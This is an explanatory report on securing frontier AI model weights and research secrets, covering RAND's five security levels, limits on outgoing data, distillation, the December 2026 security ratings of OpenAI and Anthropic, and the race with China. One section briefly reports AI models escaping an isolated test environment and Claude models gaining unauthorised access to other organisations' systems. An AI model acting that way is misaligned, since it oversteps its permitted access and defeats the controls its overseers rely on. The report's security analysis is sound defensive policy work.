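The copies may also be more dangerous than the originals. Anthropic says Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a distilled student. It also found that a student can help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects, because it has learned to reason better in general. If the student's owner publishes its weights, anyone can download the model and may get help with harmful requests that the American company's model would refuse.

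The most effective defence against distillation may be to sell a model to fewer customers. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. But a company that withholds its best model from most customers gives up revenue and may lose business to a competitor that sells a similar one. Toner warns that some measures against distillation could make American companies less competitive. Kimi K3 is already gaining users in the United States, some of whom see Chinese models as cheaper and more efficient, so customers who tire of identity checks and usage limits have an alternative.

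## Levels of protection for model weights and research secrets

Checks on customers can limit distillation, but they don't stop an intruder or employee who can reach the weights directly. How much protection the weights need depends on who wants them, since a defence that stops an amateur may barely slow an intelligence agency. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each designed to stop a stronger class of attacker. People who write American security standards now use this scale. A July workshop on AI data centres held by the US standards agency NIST (2026) included talks on a standard for SL3 and another for SL5.

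### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies, and studied past break-ins. It listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. These include stolen passwords, flaws in outdated software, bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the great majority of the 38 against real targets. The experts rated how feasible each was for each class of attacker. Eight are probably beyond amateurs, criminals and insiders but within reach of states, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook them.

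RAND defines each class by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The same definitions appear in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026).

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
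| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades |

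The top states can run the kind of operation SL4 is meant to stop more than 100 times a year, but can run only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. A company therefore needs SL5 only if its model is among a major power's most important targets. Anyone who believes that superintelligence would give its holder a decisive military advantage should expect it to be one of those targets.

### From SL1 to SL5

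A company at SL1 has basic defences. Staff log in with a password and a second proof of identity, the company updates its software fairly often, and it records who opens sensitive files.

SL2 mostly means applying the industry's best practices everywhere. The company keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops, hires outsiders to test its defences, and has a qualified team on call day and night. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at this level.

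At SL3 a company assumes the attacker may already work there. Even authorised researchers cannot read the weights directly. They use software that makes copying difficult, for example by running the model for them and returning only its answers. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make copies of the weights. The company also gives expert testers an employee's login and the system's design to find out how far a disloyal employee could get.

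SL3 also bars outside services from accessing the weights. Sharing weights is risky because a company cannot recall them once they are online. RAND cites press reports that a Meta model leaked online in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Neither leak required breaking into the company, because Meta had shared its model with outside researchers and Mistral had shared its model with a customer.

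At SL4 the company no longer trusts ordinary software at the most critical points. It keeps the weights on separate machines, whose hardware limits how much data can leave. It also uses confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. The security team has about 100 people and can veto changes to products and networks. The company maintains four layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 calls for two such layers and SL5 for eight.

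At SL5, the company keeps its research copies on a completely isolated network. Copies in daily use stay inside tamper-proof devices that can run the model but cannot output its weights. Armed guards protect the site, and nobody works on the system alone. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". It knew of no existing tamper-proof devices of this kind, and it expected companies to need help from national security agencies.

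### Limiting how much data can leave

Model weights take up far more space than most secrets, so a company can protect them by restricting outgoing traffic. If the weights fill 4 terabytes (32 trillion bits), a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second could transfer them in about 9 hours. If the company caps all outgoing traffic at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, the same transfer takes about 370 days. The cap works even if nobody notices the theft, provided that the hardware enforces it, because an intruder who controlled the software could turn off a software limit.

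However, a thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that a model can still work fairly well when each of its numbers is stored in only 4 bits. If the original uses 16 bits per number, this reduces the file to 1 terabyte, which a thief would need 93 days to copy out under the cap. According to RAND, even a quarter of some models might give a thief dangerous capabilities, and a quarter of the smaller file could be copied out in 23 days. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the file is effectively at least ten times smaller than it appears.

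At SL4, RAND suggests capping outbound data at about 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For a 4-terabyte file, that is roughly 50 kilobits per second, the speed of an old dial-up modem. At that speed, even a file ten times smaller would take two years to transfer. For the isolated network at SL5, RAND suggests a limit of 50 gigabytes a month. That is more than the SL4 cap allows for the 4-terabyte file, but several people must approve everything that leaves the network.

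A cap makes researchers' daily work harder. Much of the software they use to fix models or study their inner workings needs full access to the weights, so they would have to replace it or use it in an isolated room. Under one of RAND's options for SL3, each approved researcher could take out 1 gigabyte of results a month, and someone who used it up on a careless experiment might have to wait until the next month to take out more. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve copying the model to a new data centre.

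Selling access to the model under a cap is harder still. If each customer receives ten words a second, at six bytes a word, a 1-megabit-per-second connection can serve about 2,000 customers at once. Serving a million at once would take about 480 megabits per second, which is fast enough to carry out the whole 4-terabyte file in less than a day. A cap therefore gives much better protection to a model used only by the company's own staff than to one that serves the public. Some of RAND's experts considered caps extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt it.

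A cap also wouldn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, finding a forgotten copy on a less secure server, or tampering with data on its way in. A rival could distil the model using only its ordinary answers. A 1,000-character summary of a new training method would pass through even a 50-kilobit-per-second connection in about a sixth of a second.

### Preparing for SL5 years in advance

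A company that suddenly needs SL5 cannot put up a shielded building or redesign its chips in a few months. In the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the work that companies must start early to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The group's participants include decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and data centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

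The March 2026 draft has 43 security requirements, called controls, in 10 families. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, so it keeps the catalogue's text and adds what SL5 requires. For example, one control in the catalogue requires two people to approve any action an organisation considers sensitive enough. The overlay applies this to operations on the weights and requires at least one of the two people to hold the company's highest internal clearance.

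The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* also recommends starting from the NIST catalogue, so companies that already follow it can build on what they have. It found that, outside classified sites, existing data centre standards rarely do enough about leaked emissions, such as electromagnetic signals that can reveal what a machine is processing.

The draft covers only part of what SL5 requires, mainly buildings, hardware and staff. The buildings would follow the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle highly classified information. They would have shielding against radio signals, almost no windows, and double doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. At least two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

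The AI chips would need to keep their memory private even if an intruder controlled the computer around them. Chip designers must include this protection before manufacturing starts, so AI companies have to negotiate with them years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for some of this protection, and that commercial chip makers do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks.

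The company would sort its staff into five tiers according to their access. All staff would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and those in the top tier would accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. But the company could check staff using only the sources open to private employers. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such checks could stop a foreign state from placing a spy, or whether the government would have to take part.

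The draft also covers sabotage, whereas RAND's 2024 report deals only with theft. A company would have to quarantine all incoming data and screen it for poisoned training examples and hidden instructions to its models. Thiergart and colleagues concede that current screening methods would not stop a sophisticated attacker, so a company could follow this rule fully and still let in corrupted data.

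The design's protected network has no links to the outside world and does not serve the public, so it does not need to reach a million customers through a narrow connection. Thiergart and colleagues intend it mainly for a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself, and whose best model may be worth more in its own laboratories than on sale. The restrictions would be severe even for such a company. Code could not run alongside the weights until it had passed tests and received a digital signature. Large transfers between sites would have to travel on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model at several sites.

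The 2028–2029 target may also be too late. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028, and Amodei's remark in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its successor autonomously. If Amodei was right, companies would need SL5 between early 2027 and early 2028.

### Levels for research secrets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scale to algorithmic insights. They identified 44 attack vectors with the help of 20 experts. Most come from the 2024 list, but six are new, including coaxing an insight out of a researcher in conversation and reading it over someone's shoulder.

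Insights are harder to guard than weights because the same method may exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories at once. Outsiders can also sometimes work out a method from how the finished model behaves. Even the most valuable insights can be simple. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that an overheard phone call could leak an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

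A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but only to run or alter that particular model. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has enough compute and skilled engineers. Insights are especially useful to a country short of chips. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved, about every eight months, the compute that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. A rival that stole eight months of such progress could get the same result with half the compute.

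The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing secrets among groups so that few people know all of them. If 500 researchers all know a company's 20 most valuable methods, any one of them could give away all 20. If the company instead divides the researchers into ten groups of 50 and tells each group about two different methods, a disloyal researcher can reveal only two, and only 50 people could leak any particular method.

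Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. These levels supplement those for model weights, and a company may choose different levels for its weights and its insights. For example, it might protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at ISL2.

ISL1 adds little to SL1. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, and the company follows set procedures when staff leave. At ISL3, the company creates formal compartments, each with a list of members, and bans personal devices from AI research. It also installs software that scans for confidential files leaving the network.

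At ISL4 each compartment has separate encryption, so a spy hired by the company should be able to reach only one compartment's secrets. Staff may work remotely only from approved locations, and the company reviews what they publish and restricts their foreign travel. At ISL5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. All work on insights takes place at approved sites, which might include living quarters.

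These restrictions can slow research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different fields. A researcher in one compartment might never learn that a colleague in another has already solved the same problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more for insights than for weights. Their experts mostly agreed on ISL1 and ISL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Those from the intelligence world mostly considered shielded rooms and similar measures essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

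AI tools can also undermine compartments. A coding assistant with access to the whole company's code might reveal one group's methods to someone in another group who asks an innocent question. A company at ISL4 would not allow assistants that run on outside servers, but its own assistant could cause the same problem unless the company limited what the assistant could read based on who was using it.

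### How far to trust the levels

The five levels rest largely on expert judgement rather than controlled tests. RAND describes its feasibility ratings as a rough centre of the opinions it heard, and opinions differed most about the strongest attackers. Public cases do little to settle these disagreements because, as security officials told RAND, most attacks by capable states never become public. RAND warns that its ratings may therefore underestimate the threat.

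The sources also share authors. Sella Nevo, for instance, co-wrote both RAND reports and *AI Security Priorities*, a 2026 ranking of what the field most needs. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams.

Each level is a benchmark, and meeting it does not guarantee safety. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor rules for checking compliance. A company could adopt nearly every measure for SL4 and still lose its model through one poorly guarded copy. Even if a company's defences stop 95 per cent of attacks, a state that makes ten independent attempts has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

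Outside testing would show more than a checklist, but the methods are still immature. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what the field most needs. They ranked ways of auditing AI companies' security among the ten most important tasks, and specifications for top-quality attack tests among the ten most cost-effective. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests and audits.

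The biggest uncertainty is whether any company can stop a determined state from stealing model weights that are in constant use. A company could lock an unused copy in a vault, but a working model has to receive requests and send out answers, and engineers have to maintain the machines that run it. RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers. Some of its experts said that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, while others thought that SL3 was enough to stop everyone.

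Later work makes SL5 look more achievable, but important parts are still missing. The SL5 Standard explains how to isolate a model for internal use, but leaves open whether suitable chips will be available in time and whether links between distant sites can be made safe. Gekker and colleagues still list confidential computing and a tamper-proof device for weights among the most important things to develop or deploy. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

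Even if SL5 proves impossible, the lower levels are worth having. If SL4 works as intended, a leading state could no longer rely on the kind of operation it can run more than 100 times a year. It would have to use one of its few top-priority operations on a single company's model, and would do so only if it thought the model was more valuable than its other targets.

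## How well the leading companies are protected

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders. If the ratings are right, both companies can keep out ordinary criminals but cannot reliably protect their best models from a capable state's hackers.

### The December 2026 reviews

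According to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the newspaper got the ratings from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify its report. Other outlets describe the ratings slightly differently. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) puts both companies at SL3 or slightly below it. The summary of Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts them below SL3, but the article itself uses "at or below". The difference matters because a company just below SL3 may not withstand a disloyal employee, as a company fully at that level should.

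Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Anthropic's statement is the clearest public indication of who did the reviews, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) credits RAND only with writing the standards. A reviewer without inside access can read a company's policies and talk to people who have worked there, but can't check whether a limit on outgoing data is switched on or how many copies of the weights exist. The rating could be too harsh if the company has secret defences, or too generous if the defences it describes don't work.

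Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She may have relied partly on the same reviews, so her judgement may not be independent.

The conclusion that neither company could stop a capable state is better supported than the exact rating, because Anthropic has said much the same about itself. Faisal reports that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who string together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic did not think this level of protection was good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It added that no frontier developer met the higher standard, and that it was investing heavily to get there.

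The first exclusion may also explain the words "just below", because a company that leaves out its most sophisticated insiders could fall short of SL3 even if all its other defences worked.

Anthropic acknowledged to the Financial Times that it needed to invest more against advanced state threats, and called protecting the strongest models a matter of national security that requires government and industry to work together (Κυανούρας, 2026, *OpenAI και Anthropic*). OpenAI also stressed the security of its models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on security didn't match what they say about the risks, and that they should be "required to do a lot more". Rosen said better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information, all of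 which could slow the companies' work.

The rating covers model weights, but the companies hold other secrets that a foreign state would want. On 2 December the NSA warned that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although American officials said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. Limits on outgoing data would do little to protect a mathematical discovery that fits on a few pages. A thief could use such a discovery to decrypt old messages as well as new ones. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

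A single rating also hides differences within a company. EconoTimes points out that the level describes the companies, not their models. A company might keep an unreleased model on an isolated network while serving an older one to millions of customers from a cloud provider's data centres, and the two would be protected quite differently. The published ratings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, so they don't show whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI is better or worse protected.

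### The Hacktron intrusion

In July 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, gained access to OpenAI employees' accounts and internal code. This case provides more direct evidence, though about a narrower question. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) presents the break-in as a sign of how vulnerable frontier companies are. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reported in September that the researchers were taking part in a bug-hunting programme. In such programmes, outsiders look for flaws and report them so that the company can repair them.

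Access to employee accounts and code is not the same as access to model weights. A company at SL3 should be able to keep the weights from an intruder who has taken over an employee's account. RAND's tests for SL3 start by giving expert testers an employee's login, and Hacktron's researchers got to a similar starting point from outside. The code they reached was also valuable, because a hostile intruder could have copied algorithmic insights from it.

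According to CBS News, the team had three people, with help from an Anthropic model. RAND's SL3 attacker is a team of ten, but RAND set that number in 2024, before AI could do much of a hacker's work. If three people with a good model can now do what used to take ten, a company has to keep improving its defences just to stay at the same security level.

A friendly intrusion proves that at least one way in was open, but not that anyone hostile had found it, and the company can close it afterwards. It also reveals little about what lay beyond the point where the researchers stopped, because people in these programmes usually agree not to take or damage anything. Friendly intrusions are not a fair basis for ranking companies, because a company that never invites outsiders to attack it will have none to report and may have more undiscovered flaws.

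Repeated tests would help outsiders better judge how many flaws are left to repair. Suppose two teams work independently and each finds ten flaws that would let an attacker into a network. If five are the same, the network probably has about 20 in all (10 × 10 ÷ 5), and the teams have found most of them. If only one is the same, the total may be closer to 100, and most are still unknown. The estimate is rough because some flaws are easier to find than others.

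A company's security must also keep its own models from breaking out. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

### Anthropic's safeguards and changing promises

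Anthropic sets out its commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first released in September 2023 and describes as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). Under the policy, models with more dangerous abilities need stronger protection.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it had more than 100 security controls, aimed chiefly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for states. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, staff computers could run only approved software, and the company had begun to limit how quickly data could leave the systems that held the weights. These measures resemble some of those that RAND recommends. But this is the company's own description, and if RAND's reviewers had no access to Anthropic's systems, they could not have confirmed that the controls worked.

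Anthropic has also weakened its promises. Days before it released Claude Opus 4, it revised the policy so that the security standard for that model no longer covered sophisticated insiders, who are among the people best placed to copy the weights. Fifteen months later, in the August 2026 report, Anthropic still described such insiders as out of scope.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, with version 3 of the policy. Under earlier versions, it had promised not to train or release more dangerous models until its safeguards, including its security, met a set standard. Version 3 replaced much of this with goals for Anthropic and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's main reason was that a company that stopped alone would let less careful competitors set the pace. It also cited RAND's judgement that companies would probably need government help to reach SL5. Both reasons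 are plausible, and other companies could give them too, but promises that depend on competitors' behaviour protect the country least when competition is most intense.

Anthropic then revised the policy on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. It publishes a marked-up copy showing the changes with each revision. This makes it easier to notice when Anthropic weakens a commitment, but does not prevent it from doing so.

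Anthropic's August report also lists weight security among the barriers that could block harmful actions by its own models, alongside isolated test environments and reviews of changes to its code. A limit on outgoing data, for example, could stop a Chinese spy from copying the weights or a misaligned model from copying itself out of the company, so a weakness in such controls would increase both dangers.

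Some of Anthropic's disclosures describe threats rather than defences. The company has warned investors about job applicants with false identities, but the warning does not show how many it catches. In November it delayed training its next model, partly to improve security. Outsiders may be able to observe the delay, but they will find it much harder to judge the quality of the security work done during it.

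### OpenAI's safeguards

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, gave the harshest early account of its security. He said in an interview that year that he had written an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets or weights. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with members of the board. OpenAI later dismissed him over an alleged leak, but denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal and disputed his description of its security. He had inside knowledge but also a quarrel with his former employer, so his account is best read alongside others from the same period.

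OpenAI has since become stricter, according to press reports. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had divided sensitive projects so that only approved staff could discuss them, and had put fingerprint scanners on some office doors. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI kept some of its technology on computers without an internet connection and blocked its systems from making outside connections without approval. Separating projects is a simple form of the compartments that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend for algorithmic insights.

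Constantin noted in November 2026 that OpenAI also reportedly hires from the CIA. Former intelligence officers probably know how foreign services recruit and pressure employees, which few software engineers have had to learn. But hiring them does not by itself show that the company follows their advice.

The Alfozan case gives a rare outside view of how these measures work. OpenAI's staff found the hidden recorder within about two days, which suggests they were alert. But prosecutors also accuse Alfozan, who has pleaded not guilty, of uploading files to Dropbox. If he did this from a work computer, the restrictions on outgoing connections failed to stop him.

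OpenAI's formal promises are in its Preparedness Framework. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that OpenAI accepts in principle that a model used only inside the company may need more security than one on sale, and that this appears to be unusual among frontier companies. This matters because the strongest models are often unreleased, and a thief who took one would gain abilities that no customer could yet buy. The essay proposes that security for such models should at least be roughly enough to stop the class of attacker that SL4 covers. OpenAI would fall short of that minimum, according to the December ratings.

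In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would announce any change publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. As with Anthropic's version 3, the reason is that a company bound by its own rules could lose ground to one without any.

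### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Of the leading companies, Google DeepMind has tied its commitments most closely to RAND's scale. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended protection roughly equal to SL2 for models that could seriously help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It recommended SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for those that could fully automate it.

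These recommendations were for the whole industry, however, and Google DeepMind wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies took similar steps. It reasoned that protecting one company's weights does little good if a thief can steal an equally dangerous model from another. This is a fair point about models that can help terrorists, since a terrorist needs only one, but it is less convincing about a national lead. If only one American company has a two-year advantage, protecting its secrets matters a great deal whatever its competitors do.

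In its 2025 risk framework, xAI set a lower target: security good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. That corresponds roughly to SL3 against outsiders. A company could fully meet this target and still be unable to stop the Chinese intelligence services, so meeting it would not protect an American lead over China.

Meta's situation has changed more than the other companies'. For years it published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, so it had little reason to guard the finished files, though a leak could still let a thief use a model before its release. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised that if a model reached its highest risk category, it would stop development, limit access to a small number of experts, and protect the model from theft as far as was technically feasible and "commercially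 practicable". The last condition leaves a lot to Meta's judgement, because the measures needed to stop a state are expensive and slow down research. Meta also does some of its AI work in a closed building, which makes it harder for visitors or other employees to overhear research but would not stop hackers.

All five companies have since published fuller frameworks, as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged in July that these frameworks still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear rules about who makes the final decision. Without a threshold, an auditor has nothing definite to test, and without an independent audit, the public has to take the company's word that it followed its rules. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence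 under present conditions, so it is not neutral, but readers can check these complaints against the frameworks themselves.

The gap between promised and verified security is probably largest for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Evidence about Google's security was tested in court in the Ding case, but the events ended in 2023, so the case does not show whether Google DeepMind could stop a careless insider today.

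### Whether security has improved since 2024

In 2024, some companies do not seem to have understood the threat of theft. The Washington Times (2024) reported a story that an insider at a leading AI company told Edouard Harris, co-founder of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI risks. An AI worker had asked a security official about Chinese theft, and the official was not worried because no Chinese model resembled the company's own. Harris's team was puzzled that anyone would expect spies to reveal what they had stolen. A state that took a model's weights might use them secretly for hacking or research, or copy only the methods, so the theft might not be apparent from public rankings of Chinese models.

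In a later talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team argued that the companies were still not well enough protected. He partly blamed their incentives, but thought the problem was solvable and praised the people working on it.

Security has very probably improved since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described controls that limit access and outgoing data. A company at or near SL3 also takes the threat from disloyal employees seriously, which the security official in Harris's story showed little sign of doing. It is harder to judge how much security has improved, because the 2024 evidence is mostly anecdotes and the 2026 ratings come from unpublished reviews.

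However, the companies now have more to protect. Their models are far more capable than those of 2024, and the companies may also hold discoveries that could break widely used encryption. Attackers can now use AI too. Leading states can routinely run the kind of operation that SL4 is meant to stop, and such an operation often costs less than training a frontier model. Companies at or just below SL3 are probably better protected against criminals than they were two years ago, but a state that chose to pay for such an operation would still have a good chance of stealing a model.

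## Whether an unprotected lead helps rivals more than it helps the US

If a capable state can steal an American company's best model, the company's progress also benefits that state. Critics of the race conclude that the United States is spending heavily to arm its rival. Their argument has three premises.

1. The companies cannot keep out a determined state.
2. Such a state will try to get in.
3. It can use what it steals.

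If all three are true, every advance that comes before better security also strengthens the rival.

The December security ratings and Anthropic's own statements support the first premise. The second is likely, though how hard a state tries depends on how much it thinks the models are worth. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that China's leaders had not yet grasped what AGI would mean, and so were not using their most extreme methods. But in November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). This may be the journal's own view and not policy, but it suggests that people close to the leadership now take the idea seriously. The third premise is the hardest to judge, because a stolen model is worth much more to some thieves than to others.

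### Securing the companies or stopping

Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that trillions of dollars of American investment would be wasted if China could steal the results. He wanted the companies to improve their security and keep racing. They could start by copying quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an employee could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation. Protection against a determined state would come later, with the government's help. He thought the US would be better off with security that slowed research by 10 per cent than with no advantage at all.

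He wanted companies to protect algorithmic insights years before they needed to protect weights to the same standard. He expected GPT-4's weights to be worth little by the time AGI arrived, but he thought researchers were already inventing the methods that might produce it. He predicted that without better security, those methods would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by the middle of 2026.

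Outsiders cannot tell whether that happened. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed that China was already getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. Yet Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that Chinese companies trail by six to nine months. If Andreessen was right, those companies know nearly everything the Americans know, so something else, most likely a lack of chips, must be holding them back.

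Harjas (2026) proposes the opposite remedy in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, an essay published in December on the forum LessWrong. Harjas argues that the United States should not let its companies advance the frontier until those companies can withstand a state's hackers. A lead is meant to give time to make AI safe, and a theft at the wrong moment would eliminate it. As evidence of weak security, Harjas cites the Hacktron intrusion at OpenAI and concludes that a state could easily steal the company's secrets. Hacktron's researchers did not show that they could reach the weights, so the security ratings are better evidence of weak security.

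Aschenbrenner and Harjas disagree more about how much time is left than about the danger. Aschenbrenner warned that a country on the verge of superintelligence without adequate security would have to either press ahead and deliver superintelligence to China, or wait for better security and risk its lead. He wanted companies to start improving security early so that the country would never face that choice. Harjas thinks they didn't start early enough and favors waiting for better security.

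### What it takes to run a stolen model

A thief avoids the cost of training a model but still needs compute to run it, and China has much less compute than the United States. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one, while Wang puts it at roughly seven to one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold worldwide in recent years. Each of the top American cloud companies owned more than that, and the Chinese share had fallen over time.

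The gap may also grow. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. But Chinese companies can use more compute than they legally buy. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. Feith also points out that a company barred from buying American chips may be able to rent the same chips in an overseas data centre.

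Suppose each copy of a model needs ten chips. An American company with a million chips could run 100,000 copies at once. A rival that stole the model and had a tenth as many chips of the same quality could run 10,000. If both countries used the model for office work across their economies, the American side would get ten times as much done. But a team trying to break into one military network might need only a few hundred copies, so having fewer chips would put the rival at almost no disadvantage there.

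The thief could also shrink the model so that it runs on fewer chips. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* describes a "take and transfer" approach, in which Chinese developers would steal a large model and distil it into smaller ones. DeepSeek has already distilled its own R1 model into smaller ones. If the smaller model needed one chip per copy instead of ten, the rival in the example could run 100,000 copies on its 100,000 chips. The smaller copies would probably be less capable than the original, and the American company could shrink its model too. But a thief who doesn't need to outproduce the United States could still get a given amount of work done with far fewer chips.

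The third premise is therefore strongest for espionage, hacking and weapons research, where a modest number of copies can do a lot of harm. It is weaker for economic strength or for running a large robot army, where the number of copies matters most.

### The effect on the lead

Suppose a rival makes no progress of its own but steals the newest American model every six months. Measured by the age of the rival's best model, the American lead is zero just after each theft and grows steadily to six months just before the next, so it averages three months. If the rival needs two months to get each stolen model working, the lead ranges from two to eight months and averages five.

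This supports a common reply to the argument, that stolen models soon go out of date. A thief who succeeds only once falls steadily further behind, but one who keeps stealing new models is never behind by more than the time between thefts plus the time it takes to get each model working, however much the United States spends on research.

Now suppose American companies double their speed. The lead still averages three months, but each month contains twice as much progress, so the average gap in ability doubles. The rival also gains twice as much from each theft. Whether the United States is better off depends on the type of danger. It gains in a contest of relative strength, such as a fight over Taiwan. But going faster leaves it worse off if the danger is that a careless or hostile owner could use a powerful model to design a new disease, or could lose control of the model.

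Theft also makes it harder to use a lead for safety work. An average lead of three months is far short of the one to two years Aschenbrenner wants for that work. And because a skilled thief leaves no trace, American officials would not know whether the US was six months ahead or level with its rivals. They might slow down to make American AI safer, relying on a six-month lead that a theft had already erased.

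### What stolen insights are worth

Stolen insights, unlike stolen weights, can help a thief build one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A developer that stole this method before it was published would not have gained a finished model, but it could have greatly improved every language model it trained afterward.

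They estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, stealing 16 months of insights is worth roughly a fourfold increase in compute. A rival with one-ninth of America's compute and methods 16 months out of date can achieve only as much as an American project with one thirty-sixth of the country's compute. Stealing the missing insights would raise that to one-ninth, and the remaining gap would be due entirely to the rival having fewer chips.

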